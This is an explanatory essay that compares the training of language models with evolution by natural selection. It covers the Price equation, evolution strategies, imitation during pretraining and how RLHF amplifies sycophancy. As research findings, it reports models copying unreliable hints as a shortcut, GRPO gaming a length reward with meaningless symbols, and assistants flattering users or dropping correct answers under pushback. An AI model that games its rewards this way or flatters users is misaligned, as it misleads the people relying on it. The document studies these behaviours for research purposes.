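The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished selection of a trait from selection for it, and illustrated the difference with a toy. *From Toys to Games* (Luque, 2016) describes the toy as having several platforms, one above the other, with holes that get narrower towards the bottom. It contains balls of various sizes and colours, and the smallest balls are all green. After some shaking, only the green balls reach the bottom. This is selection of green balls but selection for small size, because size, not colour, determines which balls fall through.

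In the simulation, only quality affects the reward, so quality is like the size of the balls and the trait is like their colour. The trait is therefore a pure case of hitchhiking. The arithmetic task is a less clear case, because following a hint that is usually right is a good way to earn reward.

Suppose the right answer to a question is D and the hint is also D. The program that checks the answer only compares the model's letter with D, so D would get the same reward if the hint were B. For a single response, then, agreement with the hint doesn't cause the reward. But a disposition to copy hints does cause higher reward when the model can't work out the answer, so there is selection for it. If the hints are right 75 per cent of the time, a model that copies them is right 75 per cent of the time, while one that doesn't has to guess.

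The answer depends on whether the population consists of responses or of the circuits that produce them. For this experiment, treating the circuits as the population seems more informative, because it explains why the model went on to copy hints that were all wrong. Hint-following is a hitchhiker as Soubki and colleagues define the term, because their definition requires only that the reward not explicitly target the trait. By Sober's standard, it is closer to a shortcut that training selected for, and the researchers also call it a tempting shortcut.

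Soubki and colleagues' opening example from biology raises the same difficulty. Male long-tailed widowbirds have tail feathers about half a metre long, and females prefer long tails. The paper presents the long tail as correlated with fitness but not a cause of it. But in the 1982 experiment it cites, Malte Andersson lengthened some males' tails, and those males had more success in mating. If more matings lead to more offspring, tail length is a cause of reproductive success, and there is selection for it.

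What developers can do about an unwanted trait depends on whether the trait causes the reward. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward of any response that shows the trait. In the simulation, training could then still favour high-quality responses that lack it. But in the arithmetic task, whenever the hint was right, a penalty for agreeing with it would apply to every right answer. Making the hints less reliable would remove the advantage of copying them, and in the experiment this prevented the habit.

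Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, in a book critical of Darwinism, objected that if two traits always occur together, natural selection cannot be selection for one and not the other. Luque thinks they misunderstood evolutionary biology. In any case, the problem is less serious for training, because developers can experiment on the reward. If flattering comments score well, developers can delete the praise from one, leave the rest unchanged and have the reward model score it again. A lower score would show that the praise earned reward, and an unchanged score would suggest that something else in the comments did, such as clearer advice.

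Luque objects that the toy represents selection as a filter, although one type can also gain on another while both increase, as the bacteria in the flask did. The distinction between "selection of" and "selection for" still applies in such cases, because one can ask which property made one type grow faster.

### An identity that holds for any reweighting

The derivation of the Price equation does not depend on how training works. It requires only that the probabilities add up to 1 and that no response goes from impossible to possible during the update. The equation therefore holds for any process that changes the weights of items in a collection, including processes that are not evolution. For example, when a pollster gives more weight to young respondents because too few of them answered, the estimated support for a party changes by the covariance between weight and support.

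In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025), the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank calls the equation a simple notational description of change. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) points out that the replicator equation for separate generations has the same form as Bayesian inference, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 30 per cent chance of having an infection, and a test gives a result that is 1.649 times as likely with the infection as without it. The doctor should now put the chance at 41.4 per cent. The arithmetic is the same as in the worked example about flattery, although here the change is in the doctor's belief about one patient, not in a population.

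This is the main objection to treating the equation as evidence that training is a kind of evolution, and it also limits what the experiments can show. The Price equation had to hold for language models, although Soubki and colleagues write of testing whether it does. Their estimate of its terms could have failed, for instance because 1,024 responses were too few or because a handful of them dominated the average. The agreement to within 0.033 and the correlation of 0.98 show that the researchers could estimate the terms well from samples. They would have found the same agreement even if training had nothing else in common with natural selection.

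The equation is useful mainly because it directs attention to correlations that developers can measure. Someone who thinks only about what the reward is for might never ask what else the rewarded responses have in common. That question matters because the average value of any fixed trait of a response must change if the trait covaries with fitness. Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking unwanted traits throughout reinforcement learning as well as testing the finished model. With their method, developers can do this without knowing why a trait is spreading.

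The equation does not imply the more useful claim that traits correlated with reward before training will become more common, because its covariance is with fitness, not reward. A response's fitness can differ from its reward because all responses share the same parameters. In the arithmetic test, every hint was wrong, so agreeing with it always lost the reward, yet responses that agreed became more probable. The correlation that mattered was between agreement and reward in the training questions. The internal features generally moved in the direction of their initial correlation with reward, which is evidence for the claim in that setting. But the evidence covers only a few features of one small model, and the feature that selection favoured became less active when all the layers were trained.

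Philosophers disagree about whether the covariance represents a cause. In *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, Jeler contrasts definitions that require a trait to affect reproductive success with definitions that require only differences in fitness. Under the first kind, the trait's spread in the simulation would not count as selection acting on that trait, even though the first term of the Price equation accounts for all of the spread.

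Soubki and colleagues state that the equation accounts for changes but does not forecast them. Calculating a response's fitness requires the updated model, and by then the trait has already changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the Price equation with models that give each type a fixed fitness and can therefore be run forward for many generations. The worked example could continue for five rounds only because it assumed constant rewards and a fixed update rule. In a real model, both the correlations and the effects of an update change. Multiplying the early rise of the internal features by 20 updates would have overestimated the total, because the features soon levelled off. A forecast would need an additional assumption about how the covariance changes, which Soubki and colleagues leave to future work.

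### Frank's law and the replicator equation

Frank's paper starts from the Price equation and arrives at a more detailed formula that also covers most learning algorithms:

Δθ = M f + b + ξ.

Here θ is a list of traits or of a network's parameters. The force f is how steeply performance rises with each of them, and the metric M determines how far a given force moves them. The bias b is the change that does not come directly from the force, and ξ is random noise. The worked example has a single trait and no bias or noise. Its metric is the variance of the trait, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and its force is the difference in fitness, 0.543, so their product is again 0.114.

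In natural selection, M consists of the variances and covariances of the traits in the population. A population cannot respond to selection on a trait that does not vary, however large the advantage of changing it would be. Gradient descent updates a single list of parameters, so it has no population variation to set M, and the plain version uses the same constant for every parameter. Adam, the type of algorithm Soubki and colleagues used to train their models, adjusts M for each parameter based on earlier gradients. It also adds momentum, a tendency to keep moving in the direction of recent steps, which Frank counts as part of the bias.

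Frank presents the formula as a mathematical structure and "not an empirical hypothesis". It also covers Bayesian updating and Newton's method, which uses a function's curvature to optimise it, so the formula is no better evidence than the Price equation that training is specifically like evolution. It is useful for showing where the processes differ. Natural selection and gradient descent both move towards better performance, but selection depends on whatever variation exists, while gradient descent depends on a slope that the algorithm calculates.

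Raab, de Alfaro and Liu (2022) proved in *Conjugate Natural Selection* that natural gradient descent makes the best available approximation to the replicator equation. The equation requires a separate share for every type, but a network has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so it usually cannot change its probabilities exactly as the equation specifies. Among all the changes that small adjustments of the parameters can produce, natural gradient descent makes the one with the smallest average squared error in the growth rates of the types.

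They explain the difference from ordinary gradient descent with a journey from Rome to Chicago. The two cities have nearly the same latitude, so a traveller who treats latitude and longitude as a flat grid sets off almost due west, but the shortest route over the Earth's curved surface starts towards the north-west. Ordinary gradient descent similarly treats parameters as a flat grid, even though equal steps in them can change the probabilities by very different amounts.

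Unlike the Price equation, this result does not hold for every process that changes weights, so it is better evidence of a mathematical likeness. However, it applies to natural gradient descent, and Soubki and colleagues used ordinary gradients with Adam. Measurement is therefore needed to determine how closely the training of large models follows the replicator equation.

Raab and colleagues also note that the replicator equation cannot produce anything new. A type whose share is zero stays at zero, so modellers often add a term for mutation. The probability of a language model's response ordinarily never reaches zero, but a response with a probability of one in a trillion will almost never come up during training, and reinforcement learning cannot reward it unless it does. Such a response can become common only if updates that reward other responses also make it more probable.

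## Mutation, learning or imitation: how training changes a model

Selection only changes how common existing types are, so evolution also needs a source of new types, which in biology is mutation. A training algorithm changes a language model by adjusting its parameters, using information that no mutating organism has. How closely this resembles evolution depends partly on the stage of training, because pretraining gives the model text to copy, while reinforcement learning grades what the model writes.

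### Blind mutation and calculated gradients

A mutation is a change in an organism's DNA, often caused by a copying error. Biologists call mutation blind because a mutation's chance of occurring does not depend on whether it would help. An antibiotic kills bacteria that lack a protective mutation, but it does not prompt them to produce that particular mutation. Many mutations do harm or make no difference, and selection acts on them only once an organism carries them.

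Gradient descent calculates the effect of a change before making it. When the model gives too low a probability to the last word of "the essay lacks a thesis", the algorithm works backwards through the network from that error, calculating how a slight increase in each parameter would change the error. This procedure, called backpropagation, covers every parameter in one pass and takes about twice as much computation as running the model once. Getting the same information by trial would require changing one parameter at a time and rerunning the model after each change, which means a billion runs for a model with a billion parameters.

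The calculation holds only for small changes, so Jacob Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, classes both gradient descent and evolution as locally greedy optimisation, in which each step improves on the current state without regard to what lies further away. He regards backpropagation as a far more efficient way to find the direction that natural selection finds by trial and error.

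Reinforcement learning combines trial and error with calculation. The model samples responses at random, and after they are scored, the algorithm calculates how to make the better ones more probable. It does not calculate how slightly different wording would have changed the reward. Like survival, a score shows only how well an actual variant did. But the responses are much less random than mutations. Randomly changing the letters of a comment on an essay would produce mostly misspellings, whereas a pretrained model's samples are mostly readable comments.

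### How blind mutation can approximate a gradient

Blind mutation followed by selection can still move in the same average direction as gradient descent. Oliver Sourbut, who works on AI safety, gives a simple argument for this. Represent a genome as a list of numbers, x, and let the fitness function f(x) measure how well it suits the environment. A parent leaves two offspring, one of which carries a small random mutation, and selection picks one of the two as the next parent. The fitter one is more likely to win, though it doesn't always. Mutations in opposite directions are equally common, so without selection they would cancel out. With selection, mutations that point up the slope of f survive slightly more often than those that point down it, which leaves

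average change in x ≈ k σ² ∇f(x).

Here σ² is the variance of the mutations, and k is how much a small advantage in fitness raises the chance of winning.

Suppose, for example, that the genome consists of two numbers and only the first affects fitness, with a slope of 1. Each mutation randomly raises or lowers each number by 0.1, independently of the other. If the chance of winning follows the logistic curve, an S-shaped function, mutants with a higher first number win 52.5 per cent of the time and mutants with a lower one 47.5 per cent. The first number then rises by 0.0025 per generation on average, and the average of the second does not change. Individual generations are much noisier, because each successful mutation moves the genome by about 0.14, more than 50 times the average change.

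The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The fitness function is fixed, so it doesn't depend on the date or on the rest of the population.
2. The genome consists of a fixed number of continuous quantities.
3. Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
4. Mutations are vanishingly small.
5. The population is a single parent or its two offspring.
6. Organisms do not exchange genes, whether through sex or in other ways.

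Sourbut grants that none of these assumptions is wholly true in nature. The fitness function isn't fixed when an organism's success depends on what others do. If males are rare, for instance, parents of sons have more grandchildren, but that advantage disappears as males become common. Training with an unchanging reward model fits the assumption better than the evolution of most organisms does. Sourbut also sketches a version for large populations that do exchange genes. It assumes that the genes eventually mix throughout the population, which rules out the formation of separate species.

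Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that training a neural network by random mutations, accepted or rejected according to their effect on the loss, is equivalent, in the limit of small mutations, to gradient descent with random noise. The noise cancels out when averaged over many independent runs. In simulations, they also observed the correspondence with mutations of ordinary size.

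In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic started from a population genetics model and considered algorithms that test many random changes and keep the best. They proved that the result approaches a gradient step as the steps shrink and the number of changes tested grows without limit. The number needed can be enormous when a model has many parameters. By their formula, a quarter of random directions lie within 60 degrees of the gradient when there are three parameters, but only about one in twenty million do when there are a hundred.

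Critics of Sourbut's argument have objected to the word "equivalence". In stochastic gradient descent, the noise comes from the random choice of training data. Suppose two parameters both respond to essays about poetry, and training on the full dataset at once would change neither. A batch that happens to contain a lot of poetry will move both in the same direction. Blind mutations are just as likely to move them in opposite directions, so the two kinds of noise produce different models.

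Step size is another difference. A plain gradient step is the slope times a constant. Sourbut's only assumption about selection is that greater fitness never lowers the chance of winning, so the multiplier in his model can depend on how steep the slope is. Steps in real training are also far from vanishingly small. A critic pointed out that only the fitness function distinguishes one direction from another in the model, so it would be surprising if the average step did not follow its slope.

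Sourbut replied that these details are minor, since widely used algorithms such as Adam also alter the step size, and a model in which the environment varied at random could also have correlated noise. He claims only that natural selection, in this simplified form, belongs to the broad family of methods that take noisy gradient steps. That weaker claim seems right, and it is enough to conclude that both processes accumulate small improvements. It does not show how fast they do so, or which of many equally good solutions they reach.

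### Fine-tuning by random variation and selection

Evolution strategies make it possible to study the effect of blind variation directly, because they can train the same language model on the same reward. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, were the first to apply them successfully to all the parameters of models with billions of parameters. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

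1. Make 30 altered copies of the model by adding a different set of small random numbers to its parameters.
2. Let each copy answer the training questions, and record its reward.
3. Rescale the 30 rewards so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1.
4. Move the original parameters by the average of the 30 random changes, each weighted by its rescaled reward.

The algorithm therefore moves the model towards copies with above-average rewards and away from those with below-average rewards. It selects among whole models, whereas reinforcement learning selects among responses. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes this contrast in biological terms, with evolution evaluating "patterns of life" and reinforcement strengthening a single action.

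Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared evolution strategies with GRPO, the common version of reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model with about four billion parameters, on mathematics, chemistry, reading comprehension and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Each task had 200 training examples. When they trained a separate model for each task, 300 rounds of evolution strategies gave higher accuracy than GRPO on all four. On Countdown, accuracy was 78.6 per cent with evolution strategies and 74.5 per cent with GRPO.

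They also trained one model on the four tasks in turn. They reduced the number of rounds per task from 300 to 100 because, at 300, evolution strategies badly damaged the model's performance on earlier tasks. The table shows the models after all four tasks.

| Measure | Before training | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the original parameters | 0 | 173.00 | 1.84 |
| Share of parameters almost unchanged | 100% | 2.1% | 87.7% |
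| Accuracy on a test of general knowledge | 77.5% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| Accuracy on a test of following instructions | 79.7% | 81.9% | 78.4% |

Evolution strategies had moved the parameters 94 times as far as GRPO. Hoy and colleagues attribute this to the many directions in which a change makes little or no difference to the task. Selection cannot steer the model in those directions, so the parameters drift randomly along them. They calculate that the squared distance should be α²dT/N, where α is the step size, d the number of parameters, T the number of rounds and N the number of copies. With their step size of 0.00075, four billion parameters, 100 rounds and 30 copies, the formula gives a distance of about 87. They measured 87.28 after the first task. The formula also implies that four times as many rounds should double the distance, which fits the final measurement of 173.00. Nearly all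 of the movement was therefore random, and the part that improved the answers was too small to show in the total.

This process resembles genetic drift in biology, in which variants become common or rare by chance. Drift is stronger in small populations, just as the distance in the formula is larger when there are fewer copies. Most directions hardly matter, which may also explain why 30 copies are enough despite the calculation about random directions. The algorithm only has to find an improvement in the few directions that matter.

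The drift had side effects, since a direction that does not matter for chemistry may matter for something else. The loss of general knowledge in the table fits this explanation, although the instruction-following test showed the opposite. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) also found large changes to most parameters and suggests that they cause the forgetting. But Qiu and colleagues found that evolution strategies changed a model's answers less than GRPO did. They trained on a single task, whereas Hoy and colleagues saw the wider drift mainly when they trained on several tasks in succession.

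Qiu and colleagues trained models to give short answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct one, which for "Name one primary color" might be "Red". GRPO sometimes trained the model to produce a few meaningless symbols instead, and the researchers had to add a strong enough penalty for departing from the original model to prevent this. Evolution strategies did not produce this behaviour even without a penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because evolution strategies reward parameters whose altered copies also do well, and a trick that depends on exact parameter values would fail in most of the copies. They had no direct evidence for this explanation. Still, the same reward led to different behaviour when the source of variation changed, so reasoning from selection pressures alone can mislead.

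### Whether reinforcement learning creates new behaviour

Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model already produces at least occasionally. This may explain another result from Qiu and colleagues, who also tested the very small model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on Countdown. It solved 0.1 per cent of the puzzles before training. Two forms of reinforcement learning raised this to at most 0.5 per cent, and evolution strategies raised it to 14.4 per cent. The researchers argue that the small model produced too few good answers for reinforcement learning to build on, whereas random changes to the parameters could produce a better model to start from.

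In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) investigated what reinforcement learning adds when they control which strategies a model already knows. They invented arithmetic problems in which numbers run from 0 to 10 and then start again, like the hours on a clock, and replaced the numbers with arbitrary labels. The model has to either apply a series of operations to a starting number (evaluation) or find the starting number from the result (inversion).

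The researchers wrote two kinds of worked solutions. Forward solutions follow the operations in order, which suits evaluation. Backward solutions start at the end and undo each operation, which suits inversion. Either method can solve either type of problem, but the less suitable one requires setting up and solving an equation. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems with two to five operations, using forward solutions, backward solutions or a random mixture. Then they applied reinforcement learning to problems with six to nine operations, rewarding only a correct final answer. The table gives the accuracy on these longer problems before and after reinforcement learning.

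| Solutions in fine-tuning | Evaluation, before | Evaluation, after | Inversion, before | Inversion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% | 99.3% | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| Backward only | 11.9% | 11.6% | 38.9% | 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% | 97.1% | 27.1% | 94.1% |

At first, the model that had seen both methods chose between them at random. Within about 40 updates, it was using the forward method for evaluation and the backward method for inversion. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy selection, and it was the largest source of improvement. Biologists would compare it to selection on standing variation, meaning variants already present when the environment changes.

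Strategy improvement was slower. The model that knew only the backward method went from 38.9 to 96.0 per cent on inversion by carrying out the same method more reliably. Small gains in reliability compound over a long calculation. A model that gets each operation right 90 per cent of the time will get eight in a row right only 43 per cent of the time, but at 99 per cent reliability this rises to 92 per cent. Improvement required harder problems than those in fine-tuning. When the researchers instead used reinforcement learning on problems with two to five operations, the models with a single method became slightly worse at longer ones.

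No model discovered the method it had not seen. The researchers found the same limit when they chained problems so that each answer was needed for the next. Reinforcement learning extended models' ability from chains of two problems to chains of three to five, but only if fine-tuning had included some chains of two. A model that had practised only the separate problems did not improve.

Whether reinforcement learning creates anything new therefore depends partly on what counts as new. A correct solution with nine operations may be a text nobody has written before, although it uses an old method. The experiment also does not rule out new methods under other conditions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used a small model and at most 1,000 updates, and they acknowledge that their results conflict with an experiment in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had.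 They also cite work in which new abilities seem to have emerged from long training on difficult problems. On this evidence, selection among existing methods is the quickest route to a higher reward, but it may not be the only one.

### Pretraining as evolution

If reinforcement learning works mainly on what pretraining supplies, it matters what kind of process pretraining is. Buckman compares pretraining to human evolution. He compares in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from its prompt without any change to its parameters, to learning within a human lifetime. He draws these comparisons because gradient descent is a poor match for human learning. Pretraining takes several orders of magnitude more text than a person ever reads. Fine-tuning needs many examples where a person needs a handful, and it can wipe out earlier skills in a way that human learning does not. But a model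 can learn from a handful of examples in its prompt, much as a person would.

In *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, the linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro apply the comparison to grammar. Dutch speakers can shorten "dat is goed" (that is good) to "da's goed", but they cannot shorten "dat is" in "ik weet wat dat is" (I know what that is). Children follow this rule without being taught it by their parents, and the linguist Noam Chomsky took such cases as evidence that humans have an innate capacity for grammar. Some researchers object that language models learn grammar without one. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro reply that pretraining corresponds to the evolution of the capacity, not to a child's use of it, so a model's success has no bearing on what children are born with. They add that a network's design already favours some solutions over others, much as a genome would.

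The comparison is right about the scale of pretraining and its place in the sequence, since pretraining is slow, happens once, and produces a system that can then learn quickly. The details fit less well. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro define evolution as blind variation and environmental selection in populations over generations, then describe each gradient step as a small mutation, even though gradient steps are not blind. They treat the set of all possible parameter settings as the population, but training visits only one setting at a time. They also claim that models go through more generations than the whole history of life, based on billions of updates, but bacteria that divided just once a day for three billion years would have gone through about a trillion generations.

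Buckman raises an objection to his own proposal: large models have more parameters than human DNA has room for. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, while Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. A model is also far more capable at the start of a conversation than a baby is at birth. Evolution has to pass everything through the genome, which is too small to store a library of facts, whereas pretraining can store one in the parameters.

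A further difference is that a child does not inherit what its parents have learned. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, built this restriction into a simulation. They let each small neural network in a population learn a task by gradient descent, and chose the parents of the next generation by how well the networks did afterwards. Each offspring received a mutated copy of the parameters its parent had before learning. In a task that involved matching plants and animals to their attributes, networks that had evolved for 4,000 generations were no better at birth, but they mastered the task in 148 rounds of learning, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved. The journal's reviewers called the evidence incomplete and found it unclear how much the models differed from those in earlier studies.

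In that simulation, evolution improved the ability to learn, but the skill still had to be learned each time. In a reply to CuriousApe11 (2023) in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, the researcher Steven Byrnes says he thinks human evolution worked mostly like this, although he notes that psychologists such as Steven Pinker give learning a smaller role. Pretraining produces a model that learns quickly from its prompt, and it also puts grammar, facts and habits of style directly into the parameters that post-training starts from.

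### Reinforcement as learning within a lifetime

The psychologist B. F. Skinner studied how rewards change the behaviour of an individual animal. A rat that happens to press a lever and receives food presses the lever more often afterwards. In "Selection by Consequences" (1981), Skinner argued that this is the same kind of causation as natural selection. In both cases, behaviour varies, and its consequences then determine what persists. He extended the idea to cultures, whose practices persist if they help the group that follows them.

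Skinner's comparison fits reinforcement learning in one respect that evolution does not, because neither a rat's lever presses nor a model's responses have offspring. Reward changes the rat, which then presses the lever again, just as an update changes the parameters that produce the model's next response. The comparison also explains why rewarding one response affects responses to other prompts, since animals generalise from rewarded situations to similar ones.

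Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro describe Skinner's kind of learning as "evolution in miniature", but they deny that language models are trained this way, because a model is not an agent that receives rewards for its actions. This is right about pretraining, in which the model is shown the next word regardless of what it would have written. It is less convincing for RLHF, which they treat as an extra layer of selection comparable to the choice of mates. In RLHF, the reward depends on what the model writes, much as a rat's food in Skinner's experiments depends on whether it presses the lever.

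Training a model also differs from a rat's learning. Evolution made food rewarding to rats, whereas developers decide what earns a model its reward. A rat also learns throughout its life, but a chatbot's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. Quintin Pope has used lifetime learning as an alternative to evolution in predicting what goals models will develop, which is a separate question from how training updates their parameters.

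### Pretraining as imitation

In pretraining, the model copies text by people, who are themselves products of evolution and of learning. The mathematics of copying differs from that of selection. Suppose that 30 per cent of the writers in the training data use the spelling "colour" and the rest "color", and that nothing in the context shows which a writer prefers. Let p be the model's probability of "colour", and suppose that a single adjustable number controls it. The slope that gradient descent follows in pretraining is then

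0.3 − p.

It is positive while the model writes "colour" too rarely and negative while it does so too often. Training therefore settles at 30 per cent, the share in the text. Now suppose that developers use reinforcement learning instead, and that "colour" earns 0.5 more reward than "color". The slope becomes

0.5 × p × (1 − p).

This remains positive however common "colour" becomes, so its probability keeps rising towards 100 per cent. Selection tends to eliminate the variety in the text that imitation reproduces.

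Pretraining and reinforcement learning also differ in their effect on rare behaviour. If the model starts with "colour" at 1 per cent, the slope is 0.29 in pretraining and only about 0.005 in reinforcement learning. Pretraining can teach the model something it hardly ever does because the text supplies the example, whereas reinforcement learning depends on the model producing one. This is also why the model in *Select and Improve* that had seen only forward solutions could have learned the backward method from a set of worked examples, although it never learned it from 6-to-9-step problems and rewards.

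Imitation is a better explanation than evolution for what a model learns. A model learns grammar from grammatical sentences that people wrote, so the simpler explanation for why its grammar resembles ours is that it copied the pattern. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro instead propose convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop similar traits under similar pressures, as birds and bats did with wings. But convergence requires independent lineages, and a model trained on human writing is not independent of humans. Copying is also the simpler explanation for other human traits that show in writing, such as the habit of flattering people. It would also explain how a model can describe hunger convincingly even though none of its ancestors ever had to find food.

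A model that imitates human text may produce the same sentences as people by quite different internal means. If so, it could diverge from people in situations that the text does not cover. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro propose two tests for this. The first uses constructions so rare that they are unlikely to occur in any collection of text, but about which native speakers still have clear intuitions. The second is to teach a model an invented language that breaks the rules common to all human languages. If models had as much trouble learning it as people do, that would suggest they had acquired something like the human capacity for grammar as well as its products.

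### Studying how features arise during training

These comparisons all imply that a finished model carries traces of its training. Naomi Saphra argues that researchers should therefore study the training itself, as biologists study an organism's evolutionary history. Most research on the inner workings of models examines them only after training. Such research can show that a neuron is active when a model writes French, but not why the model developed that neuron or whether the model needs it.

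Saphra gave Quanta Magazine an example from networks that classify images. Some of their neurons respond strongly to only one kind of picture, such as pictures of cats. When researchers prevented these neurons from developing during training, the network became more accurate, so a neuron's strong response to one kind of picture does not show that the network needs it. Saphra compares such neurons to vestigial traits, which developed at an early stage and no longer serve a purpose. Switching off one of these neurons in the finished network might not reveal that the network could have developed without it, because the rest of the network may have come to depend on it in other ways.

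The order of events during training can provide better evidence. Saphra and her colleagues followed a masked language model, which learns to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. A particular internal structure appeared, and immediately afterwards the model became much better at some difficult points of grammar. If the structure had appeared long after the improvement, it could not have been the cause. The close timing does not prove that the structure caused the improvement, since some other change could have produced both.

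Saphra also compares training runs that differ only in their random starting points, to separate real connections from coincidences. If models with more of a certain structure consistently generalise in a certain way, the two are probably linked. Chance events early in training can also change a model permanently, so a single run may be unrepresentative. The same method could help establish whether a particular reward regularly produces a trait such as flattery. But companies rarely release the intermediate checkpoints of their models, and large models even more rarely have more than one training run to compare.

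## Ingratiation: why training can favour flattery

Flattery is a good test case for the comparison with evolution because researchers have looked for it in raters' choices, in reward models and at every stage of training. A language model might flatter because training rewarded it for doing so, or it might instead have copied the habit from text written by people, who often flatter one another.

### Ingratiation and sycophancy

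In 1982 the social psychologists Edward Jones and Thane Pittman listed five tactics people use to control how others see them. One is ingratiation, the attempt to be liked, usually by flattering others, agreeing with them or doing them favours. The other four are self-promotion (to seem competent), exemplification (to seem morally admirable), intimidation (to seem dangerous) and supplication (to seem in need of help). For example, a student might ingratiate himself with a teacher by telling her that her lectures are brilliant, or promote himself by mentioning his prizes.

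Jones and Pittman defined each tactic by its aim, but it is hard to observe whether a language model has aims. AI researchers mostly use the term sycophancy, which dictionaries also define by a motive, as insincere praise of the powerful for personal gain. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) say in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that recent AI research has largely dropped the motive and treats sycophancy as a pattern in what a model writes. One can likewise treat ingratiation as the kind of response that tends to win a user's favour, and leave the question of motives open.

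Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and found that the word covered quite different behaviours. They sort these by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through subtler means such as tone and omission. Three open kinds are easy to picture in the case of the weak essay:

- Agreement with a false claim. The student says that Marlowe wrote *Hamlet*, and the chatbot goes along with it.
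- Praise. The chatbot calls the essay insightful.
- Validation. The student is furious about a low mark, and the chatbot replies that the anger is justified.

Of the 70 papers, 44 dealt with open agreement with checkable claims, but only 12 with open praise and 11 with open validation of feelings. A model can show one kind of sycophancy without another. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether models give up correct answers when users object, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests how models respond to people seeking advice. Ye and colleagues also cite research that found agreement and praise are separable inside a model, so experimenters could raise or lower one without the other. Findings about agreement therefore may not apply to praise.

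Experts also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, and 94.3 per cent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they were divided on whether it includes softening criticism to spare a user's feelings.

### From raters' choices to a trained model

The explanation by selection has four steps:

1. A model's responses vary. Given the same mistaken user, it sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects the mistake.
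2. Raters are somewhat more likely to prefer a response that agrees with the user.
3. A reward model that learns from these choices gives agreement a higher reward.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the agreeing responses more probable.

In an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained on human feedback. The assistants commented more favourably on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to like it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of the questions when users challenged its answers. Accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

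Sharma and colleagues studied what raters preferred using 15,000 pairs of responses in which people had marked the better one. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the choice when the others were equal. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, and truthfulness also helped.

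The estimate holds the other features constant, so it is some evidence that raters selected for agreement itself rather than for a quality that accompanied it. An experiment would be stronger evidence, because the raters may have responded to a feature that the estimate left out.

The evidence for the fourth step was mixed. When Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against the reward model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They suggested this was because agreement is only one of several qualities that such a model rewards.

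### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when training should increase agreement with the user. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief. For each response, let A be 1 if it endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it, and let r be its reward. β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards, compared with the penalty for departing from the initial model.

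In the ideal case, training follows the same exponential rule as in the worked example about flattery, except that β multiplies the reward. If Z is the average of the factors e^(βr), the share of agreeing responses changes by

Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z,

where the covariance is taken over the initial model's responses. Agreement therefore spreads if agreeing responses have above-average factors, and declines if they have below-average ones.

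The expression e^(βr)/Z is a response's fitness over all of training, so this is the selection term of the Price equation. Soubki and colleagues needed the updated model to calculate fitness, but Shapira and colleagues need only the initial model and the reward, so their formula gives a forecast. The forecast depends on training reaching its ideal end point, which real training only approximates.

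Since A is either 0 or 1, the formula can also take the form

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here p is the initial share of agreeing responses, and m₁ and m₀ are the average factors among agreeing and correcting responses. Suppose a user believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model corrects this every time. Then p is 0 and there is no agreeing response to reward, so the change is 0 however much raters like agreement. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification almost disappears when a model is confident of its own knowledge whatever the user believes. But the formula treats each prompt separately. In a real network, rewarding agreement on other prompts could make the model agree on this one too, because the prompts share parameters.

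When training pushes gently, the kind of response with the higher average reward spreads, but when it pushes hard, a few exceptional responses can determine which kind spreads. Suppose that every correction earns 1, while nine in ten agreeing responses earn 0 and one in ten is beautifully written and earns 5. Agreement then earns 0.5 on average. With β at 0.1, the average factors are 1.065 for agreement and 1.105 for correction, so agreement declines. With β at 1, they are 15.7 and 2.7, so agreement spreads.

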